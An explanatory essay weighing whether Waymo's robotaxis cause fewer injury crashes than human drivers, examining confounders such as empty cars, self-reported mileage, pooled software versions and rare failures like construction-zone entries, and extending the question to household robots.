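On the streets where Waymo operates, its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the difference is large enough to withstand most objections. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) argues that nobody knows the answer, which is true of deaths.

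One objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes an insurance study in which Waymo had two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million miles, 92% fewer than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The second comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for drunk or distracted driving.

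Insurers want more detail than these totals provide. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that a trade association of insurers called for credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently.

The record also covers a limited range of roads and conditions. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its five areas get little snow. Weighting by neighbourhood corrects for where the cars drive but not for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The results therefore should not be extended to freeways or snowy cities.

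Empty cars also distort injury comparisons, because there are fewer people to injure. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes in the federal data involved a car with no passengers. In crashes above a severity threshold, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cases and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference. Waymo points out that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag crashes fell by the same 82%, so empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's result.

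Reporting rules make driverless cars look worse in some ways and better in others. Operators must report far more minor crashes than human drivers do, and Teoh and colleagues judged only 22% of the crashes in their data to be clearly or possibly reportable to police. But operators write the accounts on which such judgments depend. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model given the operators' accounts classified only 7 of them that way. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes to which its car may have contributed without making contact, because police records omit such vehicles for human drivers too.

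An outside review supports the view that other drivers cause many of the crashes, although it relied on the same reports. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist read reports of 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

Waymo also supplies the mileage, and IIHS had to use the company's figures because no federal rule requires operators to publish their mileage. An independent audit would be better, but the possible error seems limited. Waymo's injury-crash rate would equal the human rate only if its cars had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the reduction would be 80% instead of 82%.

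### Pooling software versions

Combining all the miles is harder to defend for estimating how safe the current software is. Jang's paper on insurance pricing treats every release as an abrupt change in risk, because the Waymo software of mid-2023 differs from that of mid-2024. Waymo replies that dividing the record would leave too few crashes to analyse, that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that it evaluates each release separately before using it.

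A version that drives 4 million miles a week for eight weeks covers 32 million miles. At Waymo's average rate, it would have about 21 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 121 for human drivers, which is enough to show that it injures people less often than human drivers do. Even with no fatal crashes, the upper bound on its fatal-crash rate would be 9.4 per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human death rate.

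The pooled figure would also change slowly after a bad update. If the version that drove the most recent 32 million miles had twice the usual injury-crash rate, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 80%. The average over all versions is good evidence about Waymo's past effect on road safety. To inform decisions about next week's software, Waymo should publish crashes and miles by version, even if the intervals are wide.

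### Repeated failures in uncommon conditions

A good average can also hide a condition in which the cars repeatedly fail. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Driving past a closure affects the 82% figure only if it leads to an injury crash, and the figure excludes freeways.

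Even failures that hurt people could have almost no effect on the average. Suppose a driverless car encounters a closure once every 100,000 miles and drives into half of the closures it encounters. Over 271 million miles, it would enter about 1,360 closures. If one entry in 100 injured somebody, there would be about 14 more injury crashes, and the reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%, even though construction workers would face a car that drives into half the closures it encounters.

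Waymo updated its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, and said all its cars had the fix by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that, a year later, the regulator began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

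For such conditions, failures per encounter are more informative than failures per mile. An operator could count how many stopped school buses its cars meet and how often the cars fail to stop. By the rule of three, about 3,000 encounters without a failure would put an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate, if the encounters came from many places and days.

### What manipulation and household robots lack

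The methods used to assess driverless cars' road record would work for other robots, and minor problems would become measurable first, as they did for cars. But most of the data used for cars has no equivalent for robots that handle objects.

Exposure for vehicles is naturally measured in miles, but for a household robot it could be measured in hours switched on, hours moving, objects handled or hours with somebody in reach. If 10,000 robots each worked two hours a day, they would accumulate 7.3 million hours in a year, compared with about 11 million hours for Waymo's whole record, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour. But if the robots worked mostly in empty homes, those hours would provide little evidence about injuries, as with warehouse robots behind barriers. Companies would need to agree on a unit for each kind of harm, such as hours near a person for collisions and objects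 handled for breakage.

Reporting is a bigger gap. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) ranks vehicle crash filings in its top tier of evidence and notes that most AI systems fall outside any framework for reporting incidents. It also warns that a raw count of incidents depends on how widely people use a system and how often anyone reports harm, as well as on how dangerous the system is. If a robot drops a pan on its owner's foot, the owner may not tell the police, an insurer or the manufacturer. The manufacturer could then report zero injuries because nobody told it about them.

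A human baseline is also harder to find for other robots than for driverless cars. People drive the same streets as Waymo's cars, and the police record many of their crashes. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often people injure a bystander while folding laundry or loading a dishwasher. Warehouses can provide a better baseline, because employers can record the injuries and hours of people doing the same work. Even there, comparing injury rates requires care because using a robot can change who bears the risk. A worker lifting a box may strain their own back, while a robot doing the same job may strike someone else.
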